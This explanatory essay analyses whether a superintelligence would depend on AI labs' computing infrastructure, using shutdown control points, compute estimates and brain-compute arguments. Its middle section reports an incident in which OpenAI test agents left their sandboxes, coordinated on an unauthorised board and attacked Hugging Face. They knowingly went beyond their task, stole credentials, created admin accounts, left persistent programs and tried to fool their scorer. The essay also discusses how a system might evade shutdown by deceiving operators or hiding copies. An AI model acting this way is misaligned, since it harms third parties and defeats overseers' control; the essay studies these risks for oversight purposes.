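# Would a superintelligence depend on a commercial lab's computing infrastructure?

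## The question and the technical background

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The most capable AI systems of 2026 run on specialised chips in large data centres, and a few companies control those chips. Suppose an AI lab, a company that trains such systems and sells access to them, built a superintelligence. Could the lab later stop it by taking away its computers? If the lab refused, could the cloud provider that rents those computers to the lab do so instead?

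Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether the US government could stop a runaway AI system by cutting off its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Cutting off electricity is also the last of the six measures they consider, and companies control the first four. First, the developer, or the customer who deploys the system, monitors it. Second, the developer or the cloud provider disconnects it from the network and cancels its credentials. Third, the developer shuts down the model. Fourth, the data-centre operator shuts down the facility. The last two measures are orders to network companies and then to the grid. Private companies would therefore be the first responsible for stopping an AI system, and what they could do depends on how the system uses their machines.

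Nobody has shown that a superintelligence is close, though some people who build AI systems believe it is. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on social media that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers examined internal data at the lab Anthropic from August to October 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, though that figure is also uncertain. Staff still use the models mainly as assistants. METR found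 no evidence that a model had, on its own, made a highly significant contribution to the most important stages of training, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details would have helped other developers go faster; ETV Bharat reproduced his post in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. All this suggests that AI systems now speed up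 the work of building their successors, on computers that the lab largely rents, though it does not amount to superintelligence.

### The path of a request

An accountant who wants Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find an error in a spreadsheet can type the question into a chat application, or her firm's software can send it through an API (application programming interface). An API lets customers' programs send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), labs typically charge for API use by the million tokens, where a token is a piece of text about as long as an English word.

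Customers usually can't see how their requests are handled, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the process after a run of faults that summer. Requests came through the company's own API, Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and were processed on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Routing software directs each request to a pool of servers, and one of the faults was in this routing. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 16 September for its own platform and Google's, and on 18 September for Amazon's. Users could see only that the answers had got worse, and they had no choice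 over the machines and software that handled their requests.

Within the pool, serving software sits between the API and the low-level programs that drive the chips, and it handles admission, scheduling, memory and output, according to *LLM-Emu* (2026). A provider runs many copies of a model at once. In a cluster like the one *Simple is Better* (2026) describes, a scheduler picks one copy for each request, and a single copy may span several chips. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the company divides each copy across tens of chips or more.

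Those chips hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Computing an answer from the weights is called inference. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes its two phases: the chips first process the accountant's whole question in parallel, then produce the answer one token at a time. At each step of the second phase, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random from the likelier candidates. (Anthropic typically keeps only the candidates whose combined probability reaches 0.99 or 0.999.) The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the calculation runs again.

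While a model generates text, the chips store a working record of the text so far. This record grows with every token, so the chips' memory limits how many requests one copy of the model can serve at once. When memory runs out, the serving software suspends some requests and frees their space, then must recompute or reload their records before resuming them. The software therefore routinely interrupts a model in the middle of an answer, and it needs no action from the model to do so.

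The finished text returns to the accountant along the same route. On the way, a filter may check it and block it if it looks harmful. The filter, the scheduler, the router, the API and the building's power supply are all control points, places where someone can observe, limit or stop an AI system.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions on computers, and it uses the same path many times. If the accountant asked an agent to correct the spreadsheet and email it to a client, the model's first output would be an instruction to open the file. Software around the model would carry out the instruction and return the file's contents as new input, and the model would then produce the next instruction. Each turn of this loop is a new request. The tools can run anywhere, including on the accountant's laptop, but the model runs wherever its weights are. If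 the operator stops inference, the agent can't choose any further actions, though programs it has already started on other machines may keep running.

### Weights, training and copies

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. Inference uses the weights and ordinarily leaves them unchanged. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in a network when the model makes mistakes, over an immense number of examples. For a leading model, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Compute is the processing power that training and inference use.

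Training produces a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, even if they could not have trained it. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. But the gap can change. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which uses more compute per answer.

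Who holds a model's weights is therefore a separate question from who trained it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only a service, which it can withdraw. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download and run the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. A lab that published the weights of a superintelligence would give up the ability to cut off access, at least for anyone with enough chips to run it, so the argument for dependence applies only to closed models.

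Even when a model's weights are closed, one arrangement weakens the developer's control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses closed weights from a lab, adapts the model to its own industry and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the lab no way to switch off the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

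### One company or three

Training and running an AI model involves three jobs, which different companies may do. The lab trains and runs the model, the cloud provider rents out computing capacity, and the data-centre owner provides the building, power and cooling. Google does all three for its Gemini models. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, describe the industry's main groups (chip vendors, cloud providers and labs) as "often overlapping". By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic owned no large data centres as of January 2026 and bought their computing from cloud providers.

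At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, different companies operate the facility, own the chips and use them. Crusoe, a data-centre company, developed and operates the site, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. In principle, OpenAI could halt a model there by stopping its software, Oracle by withdrawing the chips, and Crusoe by shutting down the facility. Anthropic rents some of its capacity from a competitor, SpaceX, which trains its own models. According to IBTimes UK, that contract can be terminated on 90 days' notice after an initial three months.

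An "operator" is any company that controls a layer a model runs on, whether a lab, a cloud provider or a data-centre owner. Having several operators may add safety because more than one company can stop the model, but it also divides knowledge and authority among them. A lab can tell which of its models is running and what customers ask of it, but it may have no authority over the building. The building's owner can cut the power but may have little idea what the machines are computing. If a shutdown requires both the knowledge and the authority, the companies have to talk to each other first.

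### The argument for dependence

The case that a superintelligence would depend on its operators rests on five premises.

1. A superintelligence needs a great deal of compute.
2. A few operators hold compute on that scale.
3. Those operators can see what runs on their machines and shut it off.
4. They would do so in time.
5. The system could not get enough compute elsewhere.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence runs only as long as the operators allow.

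The first two premises imply that the system would run on a few companies' machines. The next two are that those companies could stop it and would be ready to do so, and the fifth is that it could not move to other machines. The argument needs all five. If a superintelligence ran well on a modest number of chips, it would matter little that a few companies held the largest data centres, because many smaller owners could host it. If it needed the largest data centres but the operators noticed trouble a month late, it could do its damage during that month despite depending on them.

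"Compute" also has to refer to the same activity throughout the argument. The first premise is easiest to believe for training, which uses an enormous amount of computing power. The fifth is hardest to defend for inference, which needs fewer machines. Facts about training can support the first premise, but the argument is incomplete without facts about inference to support the fifth. A system might need an operator's machines to act at all, to become more capable or more numerous, or to affect the world at scale, and the premises can hold for one of these needs but fail for another.

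*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) states the second and third premises in a strong form. It claims that the reasoning of any agent at the frontier of ability must pass through a small number of cloud providers, and that traffic to those providers is the most reliable structural place to look for an AI system outside human control. These claims are assertions, not measurements. They fit closed models best, because the developers of those models choose the machines that hold the weights. The paper also considers agents that run entirely on local hardware, which it expects to be less visible to outsiders.

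The fourth and fifth premises are hard to separate because "in time" has no fixed length. It means before the system has done irreversible harm or started running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves on other computers. They accept that a shutdown would probably fail against a system that could do so before people detected it and gave the order. An operator that needs three days to decide may be quick enough to stop a system that needs a month to find other machines, but far too slow for one that needs an hour.

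The five premises also assume, without stating it, that the operators decide independently of the system. Colgan and colleagues name four ways in which the companies' own measures could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause all four failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so engineers should not treat them as separate faults that would rarely coincide.

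Even without deception, a lab whose research and income depended on the system would have its own reasons to leave it running. In either case, the conclusion could remain literally true, because the system would still run only as long as the operators allowed it, but their permission would no longer limit what the system did.

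## What it means for an AI system to depend on a lab

An AI system depends on a supplier for an activity if the system could not continue that activity after the supplier withdrew what it provides. A claim of dependence therefore has to specify the activity, the supplier, and how much time the system would have to find a replacement. The claim "A superintelligence would need data centres" is hard to use because it specifies none of these exactly.

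### Running, growing and reaching people

A system has running dependence on an operator if it cannot perform inference without that operator's compute. It has growth dependence if it needs the operator's compute for training or for running many more copies of itself. It has reach dependence if it needs the operator's services and customers to affect the world at scale.

Growth dependence can exist without running dependence. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) concluded that small and middle-sized countries seeking to rely less on American and Chinese AI could gain control over inference, but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. If one of these countries ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no foreign company could switch the model off, but the country would struggle to make it much more capable.

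A company can also lose the ability to offer a model to customers while still being able to run it. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, though it still had the weights. Similarly, a firm with plenty of its own chips might run an open-weight model and sell it only through a large company's app store. The store's owner could cut off the firm's access to customers but could not stop the firm from running the model.

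A system that depends on a lab to run usually depends on it to grow as well, because a system that cannot run one copy elsewhere cannot run a thousand there either. However, an agent whose inference stayed at the lab could, in principle, pay another company to train a different and more capable successor. The lab could still stop the original, but doing so would not stop the successor.

### One lab, any large operator, or any computer

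A claim that an AI system depends on a lab could mean that the system needs that particular lab, that it needs some large operator, or that it needs only chips and electricity. If it needs one particular lab, that lab can stop it without anyone else's help. If any of several large operators could host it, stopping it would require all of them to refuse. If it needs only chips and electricity, stopping it for certain would mean shutting down every computer that could run it.

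An AI system can depend on computers without depending on any lab. Every AI system built so far needs hardware and power, but so do banks and hospitals, and no single company can shut down all the world's banks. An argument that a superintelligence would depend on a lab is mistaken if it treats AI's need for computers as evidence that a lab could turn the superintelligence off.

Dependence also varies in how long it lasts. A system presently depends on an operator if withdrawing the operator's machines today would stop it immediately. The dependence is lasting if the system could not replace those machines even with months or years to find others, while chips improved and models came to need fewer of them. An operator can interrupt any system that presently depends on it, but can keep the system stopped only if the dependence is lasting.

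A system that has been shut down cannot look for new machines, because it would have to be running to do so. Unless people restart it elsewhere, it can come back only through arrangements it made before the shutdown. How long an operator leaves a system running, and what the system does in that time, therefore affect whether it stays dependent on the lab.

### Three ways of offering a model

A closed model that a lab serves through its own API depends on that lab in all three ways. The lab can stop running it, decide whether to train it further, and cut off its customers. If the lab rents its machines from a single cloud provider, the model also depends on that provider to run. This dependence lasts only until someone else obtains the weights.

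Offering a model through several clouds makes it less dependent on each cloud but not on the lab. If Amazon or Google stopped hosting Claude, Anthropic would lose capacity, perhaps much of it, but could keep the model running with the other. The lab can still withdraw the model from every customer, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But a cloud provider that holds a working copy of the weights could physically keep running the model against the lab's wishes, and only contracts and the law prevent it from doing so.

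If a university runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only the university can stop that copy. Others can run their own copies, so the model doesn't depend on the university or the developer in the long run. The university's copy would still need far more compute to grow, and it probably reaches only the university's own users.

Companies already use open-weight models in this way. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried leading commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the analysis, so staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines, The Record reported. The model was Chinese, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). Its developer could not refuse requests to a copy running on Hugging Face's computers.

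The attackers in that case were AI agents from OpenAI. They acted on other companies' computers, which could make them seem independent, but OpenAI was still running the models behind them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents' commands ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published on 26 August, attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company used only internally. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

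In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident and tightened its controls. It resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

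Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and that day they began exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices before producing the independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them had used the board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

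The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. Activity against Hugging Face also fell sharply. METR does not know why so many runs ended at once, and it attributes part of the drop in activity to the attack's failure to produce useful results. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

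Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was involved. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal networks. There was an alert about unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

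OpenAI took longer to shut down the research model everywhere. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed because it handled little traffic.

### What stayed at OpenAI

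A sandbox holds an agent's tools, not the model's weights, so an agent can act far outside its sandbox without moving any weights. OpenAI describes agents running commands and scripts on outside servers, but there is no mention in its summary of a copy of a model running there.

The public evidence neither shows that any weights left OpenAI nor rules it out. OpenAI's list of key events from 20 April to 20 July records that credentials, source code and datasets were taken, but not that weights were copied. Its August summary does not say that anyone checked whether weights had left. METR could not determine this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July. Before these reports came out, the blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* had called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy was running on someone else's computer,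 though its author thought this unlikely. The August summary does not demonstrate that.

Even proof that no weights had left the lab's servers might not show that the lab could shut the model down. A LessWrong discussion of *But have the weights left the server* raised the possibility that a model could hide copies of itself on those servers. Such a copy would still have running dependence on the lab's machines, but the lab could not deliberately stop a copy it did not know about. OpenAI does not describe the version it shut down on 29 July as hidden, but staff found it six days after reporting that the whole family was off.

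Stopping inference would almost certainly have stopped the agents from directing the attack, because every new command came from a model running at OpenAI. The fall in activity on 12 July fits this, although the lack of useful results may explain part of the fall. But it would not have undone what the agents had already set up. METR found that some agents had arranged for programs to send information to the message board after their own runs ended. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems, and separately clear material from the outside service.

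Stopping only the research model would also not have been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. A shutdown would have had to cover every model that could find and use what other agents had left. OpenAI ran all of these models, but it could not have stopped another company's agents if they had found the material.

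The agents thus had running dependence on OpenAI, but they did not need its customers to reach other companies. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, yet agents running on it entered another company's production systems. Hugging Face could block them from its own servers but could not stop their inference. The agents also gained computing power by pooling the resources of separate test runs, but all of it was OpenAI's, so their growth dependence remained.

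The incident is much weaker evidence about lasting dependence. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Neither account describes an attempt to set up a model elsewhere, so the incident cannot show how hard that would have been.

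### "Escape" and "rogue"

Many news reports, including Gold's *What went wrong* for CNN, described the incident as an escape by a rogue AI. Critics object that this language attributes motives to the software and draws attention away from the people responsible. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the Washington Post's editorial board preferred "lab leak". The board argued that "escape" suggests an actor that wanted to get out, whereas "leak" puts the responsibility on those who failed to prevent it.

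Woodward and Rogoyski call the "rogue" framing "analytically unhelpful". They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions, and that the failures were human because OpenAI had disabled safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

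The critics are right about responsibility, but the models did more than follow instructions. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular test software, not Hugging Face. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. OpenAI quotes an agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents refused to take part. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. METR's evidence supports calling the agents rogue in that sense.

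The word "escape" is misleading about dependence because it suggests that the model left OpenAI's computers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* distinguishes leaving the sandbox from copying out the weights, which it treats as something a model able to leave its sandbox might do later. "Lab leak" is misleading in the same way, because a leaked virus can spread without the laboratory, whereas these agents needed OpenAI's computers for every new command.

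## How much computing power a superintelligence would need

Relying on an operator's chips limits a system only while suitable chips are hard to find elsewhere, and how hard they are to find depends on how many the system needs. The argument's first premise is that a superintelligence would need a great many. Nobody can test this directly, because no superintelligence exists. The nearest evidence is how many chips current models need, which differs enormously between running one copy, running thousands of copies and training the model.

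### Memory and the first copy

The chips that run a model must hold its weights in memory, so memory sets the smallest number of chips that can run one copy. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, makes a good example because it is open-weight and outsiders can measure what it needs. The developer's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, or half a byte each:

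2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1.41 terabytes, which on this calculation is just enough to hold the weights.

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that Moonshot compressed most of the model to four bits per parameter but left some parts at higher precision, including the attention layers and the part that processes images. Holding the file in memory takes at least 12 H200 chips.

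The chips must also hold the working record of the text. For K3, this takes about 27 kilobytes per token on every chip, according to SGLang, a project that makes serving software. A user who ran K3 on 16 H200s reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that the weights filled about 103 gigabytes of each chip and the software set aside about 8 gigabytes for the record. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens, apparently shared among all the requests in progress. K3 can accept a million tokens in a single request, so this set-up could not have handled a request of the maximum length.

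The minimum also depends on software. When the same user tried a different serving program, the weights took up 130 gigabytes of each chip's memory, apparently because of a fault, and left too little for useful work. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a deployment guide, allots 32 H200s to one copy. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) puts the minimum at eight B300s, which can barely hold the model, or 16 of the smaller B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but K3 can run on far fewer.

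Eight chips fit in one server, so a model of this size can run without a data centre. K3 was also close to the best models when it appeared. It came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it did less well in cybersecurity tests by the British and American governments. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

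Smaller models can come close to larger ones. K2-Horizon, an open model from November 2026 with 375 billion parameters, approached two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on one test of using software tools, though it was weaker at browsing the web (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, its weights would fit on two H200s. *Think Fast* (2026) compared open-weight models on tasks they had to complete without writing out their reasoning. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, matched models more than 30 times its size, but Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, did about as well as models with one to three billion. The researchers did not adapt their methods to individual models, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Even so, the number of parameters seems to be a loose guide to what a model can do.

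Developers can also shrink a model after training by storing each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. The rental company Vast.ai offers one-bit and two-bit versions of K3, which use less than half a byte per parameter and run on a single server, according to its page *Kimi K3*.

### Speed and the number of agents

A model with enough memory to run may still run slowly. On the 16 H200s, K3 produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to 147 tokens a second, but each request received only about 2.7, roughly the pace of ordinary speech. Moonshot's commercial service delivered 32.9 tokens a second, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

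Better chips and software greatly increase speed. vLLM's developers first ran K3 at 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. They raised this to 370 by adding a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 could check all the guesses in one pass. An operator must still choose between giving one user faster answers, by spreading each calculation over several chips, and producing more text in total, by handling many requests together.

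Suppose that 16 H200s can serve 50 agents, as the user's test roughly suggests, and that an operator wants to run 30,000 agents at once:

30,000 agents ÷ 50 agents per group = 600 groups  
600 groups × 16 chips = 9,600 chips

This assumes that each agent writes only about three tokens a second and can hold only about 6,000 tokens in working memory, perhaps a dozen pages of text. An agent working through a large body of code would need far more memory. If every agent needed its own 16 chips, the same 30,000 agents would need 480,000 chips.

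The assumption could also be too pessimistic. An H200 can theoretically perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training. This estimate assumes that it achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, about 40% of that. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, and a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter used. By that measure, 16 chips could do the arithmetic for about 30,000 tokens a second, some 200 times what the test achieved. Most of the delay in the test came from things other than arithmetic, such as moving data between memory and processors. No real system would reach the full 30,000, but total output was still rising at 54 requests, so 16 chips could probably serve more agents if they had more spare memory.

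At 50 agents per 16 chips, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would have needed 224 chips. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its research model. But it suggests that a group of agents can do serious harm with a small fraction of a large data centre's chips.

### Why training is different

Training takes so many operations that speed matters far more than memory. Assume that training a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for the largest training runs of 2025, and that each chip again performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The time required is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips:

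5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 130 million seconds, or 4.1 years  
5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days

The 9,600 chips that could run 30,000 agents would therefore need four years to train one leading model, which would be far out of date by then. Few companies have 200,000 such chips on one site.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, took much less computing power to train. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it used 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in its main training stage. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used, so this stage took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the assumed leading run.

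| Training run | 16 chips | 9,600 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, main stage (3 × 10²⁴ operations) | 15 years | 9 days | 10 hours |
| Assumed leading run (5 × 10²⁶ operations) | 2,500 years | 4.1 years | 72 days |

These times assume that chips work together without losing speed as their number grows, so they understate how long larger groups would take. They also ignore memory, although training needs several times as much per parameter as inference does. They cover only the final training run and leave out the compute labs use for experiments, which Epoch AI counts separately when it estimates research spending. The gap between running and training a model may narrow, because later stages of training require models to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which is itself inference.

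With current methods, the first premise is well supported for growth dependence but poorly supported for running dependence. A lab with 200,000 chips can train systems that the owner of 9,600 chips cannot, but once the weights exist, the smaller owner could run thousands of copies of a model like K3. A superintelligence would need frontier-scale compute to run only if it were far larger than today's models, used far more computation per answer, or needed an enormous number of copies.

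### The case for frontier-scale compute

Some researchers and investors expect a superintelligence to need a great deal of computing power, mainly because of how AI has progressed so far. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. New abilities have usually appeared first in the models that cost the most to train. The 2025 version of the paper gives the example of GPT-4, which was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

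The leading labs' spending has not levelled off either. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a superintelligence also computed for longer before it answered, as recent models increasingly do, each copy might use hundreds of chips, even if its weights fitted on 16. A system doing AI research would also need chips to run experiments, however fast it could think.

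This record shows how much computing power labs used, which may be more than they needed. Labs with plenty of chips have had good reason to use them, and may have neglected methods that need fewer. K3 became a test case in July 2026. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written a week before one account of its release that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3, from a company of about 300 people, then seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though it fell short of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that American export controls and investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

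Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed. He thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, where its performance might be about what one would expect from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index also fit the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 weakens the claim that only the companies with the most chips can come close to the frontier, but it does little to show that size has stopped mattering, since Moonshot came close by building what Fortune (2026) called the largest open-weight language model available.

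### The case that far less may suffice

The human brain is the main reason to think that current models use far more compute than intelligence requires. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single H200 can draw 700. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the brain's computing power in operations per second.

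One of Carlsmith's methods starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on 0.1 to one signal a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At one to 100 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After comparing this with other methods, including one based on the brain's energy use, he concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

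At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, three H200s exceed the brain's assumed rate of 10¹⁵, and 9,600 could match about 3,800 brains. Learning also appears to need little computation. At the assumed rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, a third of what K2's main training took and one five-hundredth of the assumed total for the leading training run. If AI systems could learn as efficiently as people do, the 9,600 chips could give one the equivalent of 30 years of learning in about three days.

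Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument from evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, yet people can do science and chimpanzees cannot. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that improvements in how a mind works can matter much more than its size, and that an AI able to improve its own design might gain a great deal without more hardware. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares proposed that an international authority monitor anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight H200s could not hold K3's weights in their released form, so the proposal makes sense only if future methods might need much less hardware than current ones.

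Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain's outer layer, the cortex, relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. He expects that an AI system using such a method could match human ability and speed on about one consumer gaming chip, and could also learn from scratch on it. If he is right, the efficiency of today's language models is a poor guide to the minimum computing power a superintelligence would need, because a superintelligence would come from a different kind of program.

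The brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, but not that people know how to achieve it. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design, which a newborn inherits. Carlsmith's estimate is also extremely uncertain. If matching one brain takes 10²¹ operations a second, it would require 2.5 million H200s.

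Memory may be a greater obstacle than speed, as it is for K3. If a brain-like system had to store half a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need 50 terabytes, the memory of about 355 H200s. It would need ten times as much for 10¹⁵ synapses. Nobody knows whether it would have to store them all. A person may know far less than the number of synapses suggests, in which case software could store the same knowledge much more compactly.

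Matching one person is also a lower standard than superintelligence, but a system could exceed a person by working faster or running as many copies, and on Carlsmith's central estimate a few thousand chips would be enough for that. The brain argument therefore considerably weakens the first premise as a claim about what is possible. It is a much weaker guide to how the first superintelligence will be built, because a lab might well use enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods.

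If a superintelligence needed a huge data centre at first but later discovered how to run on a few chips, the first premise would no longer be true. Having to run experiments might slow that discovery, but the lab could not rely on the original requirement indefinitely.

### What efficiency does to the minimum

Even without such a discovery, the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Pilz and colleagues separate two causes. Chips get cheaper for the work they do, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. If *i* is the money that a developer spends on training, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, then:

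performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

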